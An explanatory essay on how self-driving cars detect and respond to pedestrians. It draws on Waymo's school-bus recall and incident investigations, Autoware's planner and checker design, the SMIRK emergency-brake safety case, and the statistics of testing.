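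In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a conflict between two sensible instructions. The software stopped for school buses, but it also had features to keep the car from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include school buses. Sometimes a car that had stopped for a bus determined that it was in the bus's way and drove past the stop arm to clear the road.

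Those features were not new, but according to Waymo the behaviour appeared only with an August 2025 software release, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. An engineer who reviewed only the instructions about buses would have found no change. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

A designer can settle such conflicts with weights or with a ranking. In this invented example with weights, the car chooses whichever action has the lower penalty:

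```
passing a stopped school bus       20
staying in another vehicle's way   1 per second
after 20 seconds                   driving on has the lower penalty
```

When rules are ranked, the software compares the actions on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if they tie. If staying stopped for the bus ranks above keeping out of its way, the car won't pass, however long the delay. Waymo doesn't say whether engineers wrote these features by hand or trained them, or how the software weighed them. It reports only that the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

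Under strict ranking, a car that mistakes a parked bus for one letting children off could wait behind it indefinitely. One remedy is to ask a person, as happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

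The car responded correctly at first, but the human check overrode that response. A check is cautionary or exempting depending on which way it can change the outcome, and this one was exempting because it could release the car. If remote assistants could only tell a car to stay stopped, a wrong answer would cause a delay instead of a violation, but they couldn't help a car that was stuck for no reason.

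Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer credited the Austin school district with reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year. Recordings of that street would show most drivers going past the bus, so a model trained to imitate them could learn to do the same. Where many people break a rule, an explicit instruction can be a better guide than their behaviour.

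### Did the fix work?

Violations continued after Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Austin's school district had documented 23 violations by late January. The district asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons. CBS News reports that Waymo had refused a similar request earlier.

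NHTSA has opened a second inquiry, a recall query, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA said in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March.

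Both statements can be true. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before the update was complete, and nearly a year passed between the update and the new inquiry. If incidents had continued at a constant weekly rate, more than four in five would have come after the update. A majority of incidents after the update therefore means that the update did not end the problem, but not that the rate rose or even stayed the same.

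The January incident in Austin suggests one reason. The recall fixed a case in which a car drove on to get out of a bus's way, but in January the car drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB began investigating in January 2026 and expected to need 12 to 14 months. It has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the Austin incidents.

### How slowly should a car pass a school?

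On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB opened that investigation, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl on her way to school. She was crossing mid-block in a school zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the video evidence: she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and hurried across between that car and the one ahead. She reported minor injuries.

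Police said the girl had entered the road outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. Waymo states that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, so the software evidently did not look for people only at crosswalks.

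In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison concerns reaction time, because it puts the human driver in the same situation. It leaves out a driver who sees children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars, and slows down before anyone runs out. NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time.

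A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed may have mattered. When a car brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount, whatever its starting speed.

```
fall in squared speed            17² − 6²    = 253
highest speed that reaches zero  √253        ≈ 15.9 mph
```

If the car had started braking at the same point from 15 mph instead of 17, it would have stopped before reaching her. Waymo's speeds are approximate, and a slower car would not have been in exactly the same place when she appeared, so the speed from which it could have stopped in time could be somewhat different. But even slowing down slightly beforehand might have prevented the collision.

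The outcome doesn't show why the car was travelling at 17 mph. Its software may have already slowed the car for the school, or may have treated the street like any other. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and give no probable cause.

A crosswalk rule would have helped only if the car had already been slowing for the nearby crosswalk. Something like Autoware's Occlusion Spot program, which slows the car wherever a person could be hidden, fits this case better. A row of standing cars beside a school is a reason for caution along its whole length, and nobody could have marked on a map in advance the point where the girl stepped out.

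### Putting rules around a learned planner

Many of these judgements are hard to write as rules, and developers increasingly want planners to learn them. Autoware's *autonomous driving stack architecture* argues that a learned planner can pick up merging and giving way from human driving data, and can adapt to local habits that differ between London and Mumbai. A model can also learn that a person leaning forward at a kerb is probably about to cross, a cue that is hard to express as a margin in seconds. But the drivers it learns from may also pass stopped school buses, and the model could learn to do the same.

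The usual compromise is to let the model propose a path and have rules check it. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* sets out a design of this kind, in which one or more generators propose paths and a selector chooses among them:

1. Each generator, which can be a learned model or a traditional planner, proposes one or more paths with speeds.
2. A safety gate removes the paths that break traffic rules, leave the drivable area or fail another check.
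3. A ranking step scores the remaining paths and sends the best to the steering and brakes.

Suppose a learned planner proposes three paths for a street where someone is approaching a crosswalk. One holds 50 km/h, one slows to 30 km/h and one stops. A gate with the 4-second crosswalk rule might remove the first two. The rule stays explicit, so engineers can read and test it, while the model still decides how to brake and where to stop. But if all three paths continue through the crosswalk, the gate rejects them all and the car has no plan. Autoware's design therefore includes a simple rule-based planner as a backup.

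Version 2.0.0 does not yet run this arrangement. Users choose between the traditional planner, which is the default, and a learned one called the Diffusion Planner. The safety gate, ranking step and backup planner have been written, but Autoware doesn't launch them. With the learned planner, Autoware adjusts the first proposed path and then sends it to a validator. The validator's listed checks cover delays, badly formed paths, collisions at intersections and collisions from behind, but not yielding at a crosswalk. Users who switch to the learned planner today seem to lose the explicit crosswalk rule before its replacement is running.

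When the validator finds an invalid path, it can substitute the last valid one. This is reasonable if the new path contains an impossible zigzag, but it would be a poor response to a person who has just stepped out, because the last valid path was planned before then and may lead straight ahead.

Developers can also combine explicit rules with learned models in prediction. *FOV-RVO Velocity Obstacle Based Pedestrian Motion Predictor* describes a method that predicts where pedestrians will walk from the map and explicit knowledge of how people move, without any training data. Its developers then added a trained network and combined the two sets of predictions. On recordings of city trips in Tartu, Estonia, the knowledge-based method outperformed the learned methods they compared it with when each could offer only one predicted path, on measures that included the distance from people's actual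 paths and how often the prediction missed altogether. This shows that learned methods don't always predict pedestrians' paths better, although the test covered only one city and a smaller prediction error does not necessarily lead to fewer collisions.

### Safe distances and what they assume

Instead of rules for particular places, a checker can enforce a distance at which the car can always stop in time. The best-known set of such formulas is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It assumes that the car may still be accelerating during its response time and then brakes at no less than a set rate. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking at 5, a car at 50 km/h needs this much room to stop for something stationary:

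```
distance during the response    13.9 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5² / 2    ≈ 7.2 m
speed at the end of it          13.9 + 2 × 0.5               = 14.9 m/s
distance while braking          14.9² / (2 × 5)              ≈ 22.2 m
safe distance                                                ≈ 29 m
```

When one car follows another, the formula subtracts the distance the vehicle in front needs to stop when braking as hard as it can. The result applies to any planner, learned or not, and engineers can prove its consequences.

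The proof depends on assumptions about how other people will behave, and these are hard to make for pedestrians. Someone on the pavement 2 metres from the car's path, running at 3 metres per second, could reach that path in two thirds of a second. The car travels 9 metres in that time, so anyone between 9 and 29 metres ahead could run out too late for it to stop. To rule this out, the car would have to pass everyone at about walking pace, even if the rule ignored the possible acceleration.

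Nobody would accept such a car, so designers assume that people on the pavement will usually stay there, and must decide when to drop that assumption. Dropping it only near a crosswalk puts the old exempting rule back into the safety layer, where it would override a learned model that had correctly predicted a crossing elsewhere, or at least fail to correct one that hadn't. Dropping it as soon as a person leans, turns or steps towards the road is safer but harder to put into a formula.

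### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checker is most useful when it fails at different times from the planner. Suppose a learned planner fails to respond to a person in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and a rule-based checker misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1 of every 100,000 encounters.

If half of the planner's failures happen because the person is missing from the list of detected objects, a checker that uses the same list cannot catch those failures.

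```
failures with independent checks     0.001 × 0.01                     = 1 in 100,000
failures with a shared object list   0.001 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01)   ≈ 1 in 2,000
```

The shared list makes the combination fail about 50 times as often as it would if failures were independent. Improving the checker's rules would hardly help, because even perfect rules would leave 1 failure in 2,000.

In Autoware, the Diffusion Planner relies on tracked objects, as do the crosswalk program, Run Out and Obstacle Stop in the traditional planner. If the perception software fails to detect someone carrying a mattress, switching planners doesn't help. The emergency brake may still respond, because it uses the lidar's distance measurements directly. If the lidar has failed or spray is scattering its pulses, the brake may fail too.

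More independent hardware helps with this. Volvo's braking system in the Tempe car, which Uber had switched off, had its own radar and camera, so a labelling fault in Uber's software would not have affected it. The drawback is a second source of false alarms, and somebody has to decide which system controls the brakes when the two conflict.

The planner and the checker may also take crosswalk locations from the same map. In that case, a checker that enforces yielding at mapped crosswalks cannot correct a planner that misses an unmapped one.

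### When the crosswalk is the destination

For blind pedestrians, the task is to find the crosswalk itself. At an unfamiliar corner, they may want a phone or wearable camera to tell them whether there is a crosswalk in front of them and which direction it runs.

When a car's software detects pedestrians, missing someone is far worse than a false alarm. The opposite is true of a guidance app that detects crosswalks. If the app misses a crosswalk, its user may have to walk on to the next corner, but if it reports one that isn't there, it may send them into traffic where drivers don't expect anybody.

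If a wrong report is 1,000 times as bad as a missed crosswalk, the app should report a crosswalk only when the estimated probability is at least 99.9%. This threshold comes from the earlier braking formula with the two mistakes swapped. The car's threshold was 0.1%, so a developer who reused a car's crosswalk detector without changing the threshold could build a dangerous app, even if the detector was excellent.

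The direction of a crosswalk matters as much as whether there is one. Someone who starts in the middle of a crosswalk 3 metres wide has 1.5 metres to spare on each side. They will leave it before the far kerb if their heading is off by more than 12 degrees on a two-lane street 7 metres wide, or 6 degrees on a four-lane street 14 metres wide. The app would have to keep correcting them as they walk, using stripes that other people or a stopped car may partly cover.

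An app that recognises only paint would also miss the unmarked crosswalks at many American intersections, where its user can legally cross. Greer and Trivedi's method of estimating crosswalks from where people walk could help find some of these, but a route that sighted people use may require judging gaps in traffic by eye. Once the user steps off the kerb, the app needs to look beyond the crosswalk for turning cars and for cyclists from any direction.

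## How can either design be tested and shown to be safe?

If a rule tells the software to look for pedestrians only within 20 metres of a crosswalk, testers can check it with one dummy on each side of the limit, but this shows only that the software does what its designers required. A car that passed could still hit someone crossing 100 metres from the crosswalk. The mistake is in the requirement, so testers can't find it by checking the code against that requirement.

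Engineers call that comparison *verification*. Validation checks whether a system that meets its requirements is safe in real use. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), the established car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, while the newer ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as intended but aren't good enough for the situation. Much of what went wrong in Tempe was of the second kind, because the software was working as Uber had designed it to when it discarded Herzberg's tracking history and held back the brakes.

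A written rule is easy to test once somebody questions the assumption behind it. If a tester puts a dummy in the road 100 metres from the crosswalk, software that searches only at crosswalks will miss it every time. A learned detector might find that dummy and miss the next person, so testers learn much less about it from one passed test.

### What should testers check a detector against?

Nobody has a complete definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so engineers train detectors on examples instead of writing them by hand. Testers can compare a detector's output with human labels on particular images, but they have no general rule for determining the correct output on an unlabeled image.

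They can still write a partial specification, a list of properties that any correct detector must have. For example, a detector that finds a person in an image should still find that person when the image is slightly darker, or when someone edits out the crosswalk, as in the paired test described earlier. A detector that violates any property on the list has a fault, but one that satisfies them all may still have faults that nobody thought to check for.

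Czarnecki and Salay (2019) write in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* that a specification for pedestrian detection may list what the software has to perceive, such as a person's pose, movement and activity, and the conditions that could make this harder, including lighting, clothing, obstructions and the situation. It may also set a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing for each scenario.

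The crosswalk belongs under "situation" because leaving it out can hide a fault. Suppose a specification requires only that a detector find 99% of pedestrians, and 86% of the pedestrians in the test images are in crosswalks, as on the average Washington block. A detector that finds everyone in the crosswalks can miss 7% of the people elsewhere and still pass. Separate requirements for the two groups would expose the difference in detection rates.

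*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses another kind of partial specification, a "perception contract", which bounds the errors of a learned component. The aim is to correct the component's output so that a controller that would be safe with perfect perception stays safe with imperfect perception. If the software estimates that the vehicle ahead is 50 metres away and the contract allows an error of 5 metres, the controller can act as though the distance were 45 metres. A bound on distance errors helps with measurements, but it does not help when the detector misses a person, because there is no distance to correct.

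### A safety case for a learned emergency brake

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. Companies rarely publish theirs in full. Borg and colleagues, a Swedish group from industry and academia, published one for the learned part of SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake for pedestrians. They built SMIRK for a driving simulator and warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. It works in five steps:

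1. Radar detects an object, and the software continues if a collision is less than 4 seconds away at the current speeds and directions.
2. A neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian.
3. A monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. Hand-written rules check that the result is plausible, for instance that the pedestrian isn't flying.
5. The car brakes as hard as it can.

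None of these steps uses a crosswalk, and the simulated pedestrians cross at many angles. But steps 2 to 4 can only prevent braking, so a mistake in any of them can cancel a correct radar warning.

SMIRK is designed for a very narrow set of conditions, called its operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing or moving in a straight line at constant speed. The requirements cover only upright people, not someone who has fallen over. Even this narrow domain required 34 pieces of documentation and evidence under AMLAS, a method from the University of York.

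The team required that the network miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7% of images. The limit can be this high because the camera supplies ten images a second, so a single miss delays detection by only a tenth of a second, or about 2 metres at 70 km/h. Several misses in a row are more dangerous, so the team also required that in 99% of sequences of five images, the network miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.

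SMIRK could cause harm in two ways, by missing a pedestrian or by emergency braking needlessly. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but also as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. A driver has almost no chance to counteract needless emergency braking. A driverless taxi has no driver to brake when the software misses a pedestrian, so its developers couldn't reuse this part of the argument.

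### Whom did the monitor reject?

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it learned only from the training images, it usually reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and doesn't brake for it.

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 new images, 97% of which showed a pedestrian. The rest included cubes and pyramids, for which the car should not brake. These are the results within 80 metres:

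| Errors | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

About half of the 330 false positives were pyramids, all of which the monitor rejected. The other half were children the network found but boxed inaccurately. The test counts a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. A box around only the top 45% of a child therefore counts as a false positive, even though braking would be right.

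In exchange, the monitor made SMIRK miss the pedestrian in 2,762 more images, all with the pedestrian within 50 metres. Men account for 2,546 (92%) of the additional misses, and the only man in this part of the data was a construction worker. The training images had shown a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business-casual clothes. The monitor probably rejected the construction worker because he was dressed differently from all three.

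This is the same kind of mistake as the crosswalk rule. The software had found a person, but a condition about what people normally look like then cancelled the response, even though nobody had written a rule about clothing. SMIRK's policy of "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" makes this worse, because after one rejection the car won't brake for that person, however clearly later images show him.

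The trade may look better on a real road, where a car passes far more signs and bins than people, so the monitor could prevent many more false alarms for each person it rejects. But SMIRK responds to unfamiliar input by not braking, which is safe only if unfamiliar objects are never people. Slowing down and looking again would avoid much of the danger.

The monitor also affected whether SMIRK met its requirements. With the monitor on, the network missed the pedestrian at least twice in 2.3% of five-image sequences. The requirement allows 1%, but Borg and colleagues used a limit of 3% in their results table and reported a pass. Without the monitor, the figure was 0.13%, which is within both limits. The discrepancy between the limits is easy to find because they published everything, but similar slips could go unnoticed in a private safety case.

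In simulated drives, SMIRK began braking for the pedestrian in all 25 basic scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the person started only 15 to 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a cone, pyramid or other shape. The car avoided the construction worker in all four scenarios that included him, so these tests alone would not have revealed the monitor's problem with him.

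Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Apart from drifting clouds, the simulated scenery barely changes, and it contains only what somebody has added. All the simulated pedestrians have the same radar signature. The companies involved were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability, which may help explain why complete safety cases are so rare.

### Which crossings do the test data contain?

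SMIRK's data never show two people at once. Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *PCICF*, extended them to groups of up to three people from each side of the road. They used four arrangements of people per side, which gives 8 patterns with everyone walking in the same direction. For people crossing in both directions, they combined the arrangements with six differences in timing:

```
one direction      4 × 2        =   8
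both directions    4 × 4 × 6    =  96
total                             104
```

These patterns then served as a dictionary for classifying real crossings. The software detects and tracks people in a video and measures how much they overlap with each of six boxes across the road. It combines the six values into one number per image, so a whole crossing becomes a series of numbers that looks like a barcode. It then searches the dictionary for the most similar barcodes.

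Gu and colleagues tried this on 158 crossings from PIE, the Toronto recordings used in several of the prediction studies above. For people crossing alone, the software chose the right pattern in 85% of crossings from the left and 80% from the right. One error occurred because it counted a person printed on the side of a tram as a second pedestrian. For groups crossing in both directions, the best match was often only 20% to 35% similar.

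A testing team can use such a classifier to find gaps in its data. In this selection from PIE, 111 of the 158 crossings involve one person and only 8 involve people walking in both directions, so a good average score would be weak evidence of how a system performs at busy crossings. But the patterns cover only how many people cross, in which direction and in what formation. To find out how many crossings are mid-block, a team would have to add the location of the nearest crosswalk.

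The software also discards anyone who doesn't get far enough across the view. Someone who steps out, sees the car and turns back would therefore not be counted as crossing, although the car needs to respond to that person too.

### Simulated pedestrians who use only crosswalks

A team can simulate rare crossings instead of waiting for them to happen, but only if the simulated pedestrians can cross that way. In the traffic simulator GeoScenario2, a decision tree controls each pedestrian. GeoScenario2's *Behaviour Layer* lists the available actions: walk along the current lane, stop, choose a crosswalk, wait at it, enter it and leave it. A pedestrian can be more or less aggressive and can speed up to beat a red light. The list has no action for crossing away from a crosswalk, though users can add other actions.

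A car that looks for people only near crosswalks would do very well in a simulation where every pedestrian uses a crosswalk and the car has a perfect map. The first two factors in the earlier recall formula, *q* × *c* × *r*, would both be 1, so recall would equal *r*, the share of people the car finds when it looks.

| Recall | Searches only at crosswalks | Searches everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.95 | 0.95 |
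| Street, with the earlier illustrative values | 0.21 | 0.95 |

Both designs get the same score in the simulator, and running it a million more times would only make the team more confident in the mistaken conclusion that they are equally safe.

More realistic behaviour doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, trained a simulated pedestrian by reinforcement learning instead of writing a decision tree. The pedestrian can stop, walk, run or step back, and chooses again every 0.3 seconds. It judges distances imprecisely, considers only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, and takes about a third of a second to act on a new decision. It earns 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 for being hit, with small penalties for delay, close calls and effort.

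From this, the simulated pedestrian learned to hesitate in heavy traffic, accept smaller gaps after a long wait and retreat when a crossing became dangerous. Vehicles hit it in 7.5% of 10,000 trials, compared with 23.3% for the standard pedestrian in the same simulator. Both rates are far higher than for real pedestrians, but a pedestrian that hesitates and turns back is a more useful test of a car than one that follows a fixed path.

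Yet this pedestrian also crosses only at marked crosswalks, and Wang and colleagues list jaywalking among the situations they haven't covered. Testers could perhaps simulate jaywalking by giving the pedestrian a crosswalk that is neither painted on the simulated road nor stored in the car's map. They would need to check the result against real behaviour, because people may cross differently mid-block. On the Washington blocks, for instance, pedestrians gave way to cars more often when they crossed mid-block.

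If the car fails to brake but the simulated pedestrian jumps back, the simulator records no collision, and the test can miss the fault. Testers should therefore also record when the car began to brake.

Track tests with real cars and dummies avoid some of the simulator's simplifications, but they cover far fewer situations. Thatcham Research's XC90 test, for example, covered one kind of encounter. Any fixed set of braking tests also covers only some situations. If every test takes place at a painted crosswalk, a car that looks for pedestrians only at crosswalks can pass them all. Tests on a road without a crosswalk would reveal that restriction, but might still miss a learned detector's trouble detecting people in particular clothes or surroundings.

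### How many clean encounters are enough?

Suppose a car fails to respond properly to a person crossing mid-block with probability *p*, and that encounters are independent. The probability of *n* encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this probability to 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
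n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n        because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

After *n* encounters without a failure, a team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If one fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. Even 1 in 10,000 is not especially safe, because a fleet with 1,000 such encounters a day would have a failure every ten days on average.

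All 30,000 encounters have to be mid-block. If a team records 30,000 crossings with the same split as the average Washington block, only about 4,200 are away from a crosswalk, enough to show only that the mid-block failure rate is below roughly 1 in 1,400. The team would have to record about 216,000 crossings to get 30,000 mid-block ones.

Test cases also have to be varied. Testing a system on 30,000 people crossing the same grassy median in daylight would reveal little about how it performs on a dark road in the rain. SMIRK's 208,884 test images show only three different human figures, so for judging whether the detector can recognize unfamiliar people, the sample size is closer to three than to 200,000. SMIRK's 25 basic scenarios would be too few even if they were a random sample of real encounters, because passing all 25 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

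The count may also have to start again after every software update. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared only with a new release, so an earlier clean record would have been misleading. A company can carry old results over if it can show that an update doesn't affect how the car responds to pedestrians. That is easier to show when engineers have changed one line of code than when they have retrained a whole network.

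A simulator can produce 30,000 encounters overnight, but those results can only bound the failure rate for simulated pedestrians. Road data are realistic but slow to collect, and nobody should collect them by letting an unproven car drive at people. A team can use simulation and track tests to find and fix faults, then drive on the road with a trained operator to check that real encounters go as the simulator predicted.

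### Recording an assumption and checking it on the road

Under ISO 21448, as Borg and colleagues summarise it, developers identify each risk and the conditions that could trigger it, then decide whether the system's expected response is acceptable. If it isn't, they have to change the function. A crosswalk-only search fails this step before any testing, because the system is expected to do nothing when a person crosses mid-block.

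Under the standard, developers should also look for dangerous situations they don't yet know about. Gu and colleagues cite one of its examples, in which detection software ignores a person on a skateboard because they are moving faster than the pedestrians in the training data. A companion document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with the data, including whether they cover enough variation in people's size, age and pose. Developers should also check for variation in where people cross.

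Some assumptions will remain, and developers can write each one down in a form that others can check. For the soft prior used earlier, a record might look like this:

```
assumption      2 in 100 people standing at a kerb with no crosswalk are about to cross
used in         prediction
evidence        observations on named streets, with dates and times
if too low      the car starts braking later when someone steps out
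warning sign    more than 30 crossings per 1,000 people
response        raise the starting probability, retest, and drive more slowly until then
```

If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 1,000 people will contain more than 30 mid-block crossings only about 1% of the time, so this warning sign is unlikely to appear by chance. The company should check the rate separately for each district and time of day, because the citywide average could be low even if a third of people cross mid-block at one subway station.

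SMIRK's safety case includes a similar record of known weaknesses. It lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's unreliability at close range. The team switched the monitor off within 10 metres because of that unreliability. Engineers working on other parts of the car can use the record to plan for these errors.

A car that looks for pedestrians only at crosswalks collects no evidence of pedestrians elsewhere, so the company needs another source of evidence to test the rule. This source must not be limited to crosswalks. It could be a lidar occupancy grid, a separate emergency brake, or reports from the people who supervise the cars.

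Before the Tempe crash, Uber could have drawn on its operators' encounters with jaywalkers. If the company had recorded the missing crossing goal as an assumption, with "operator reports a jaywalker" as its warning sign, the first report would have been enough reason to revisit that assumption.
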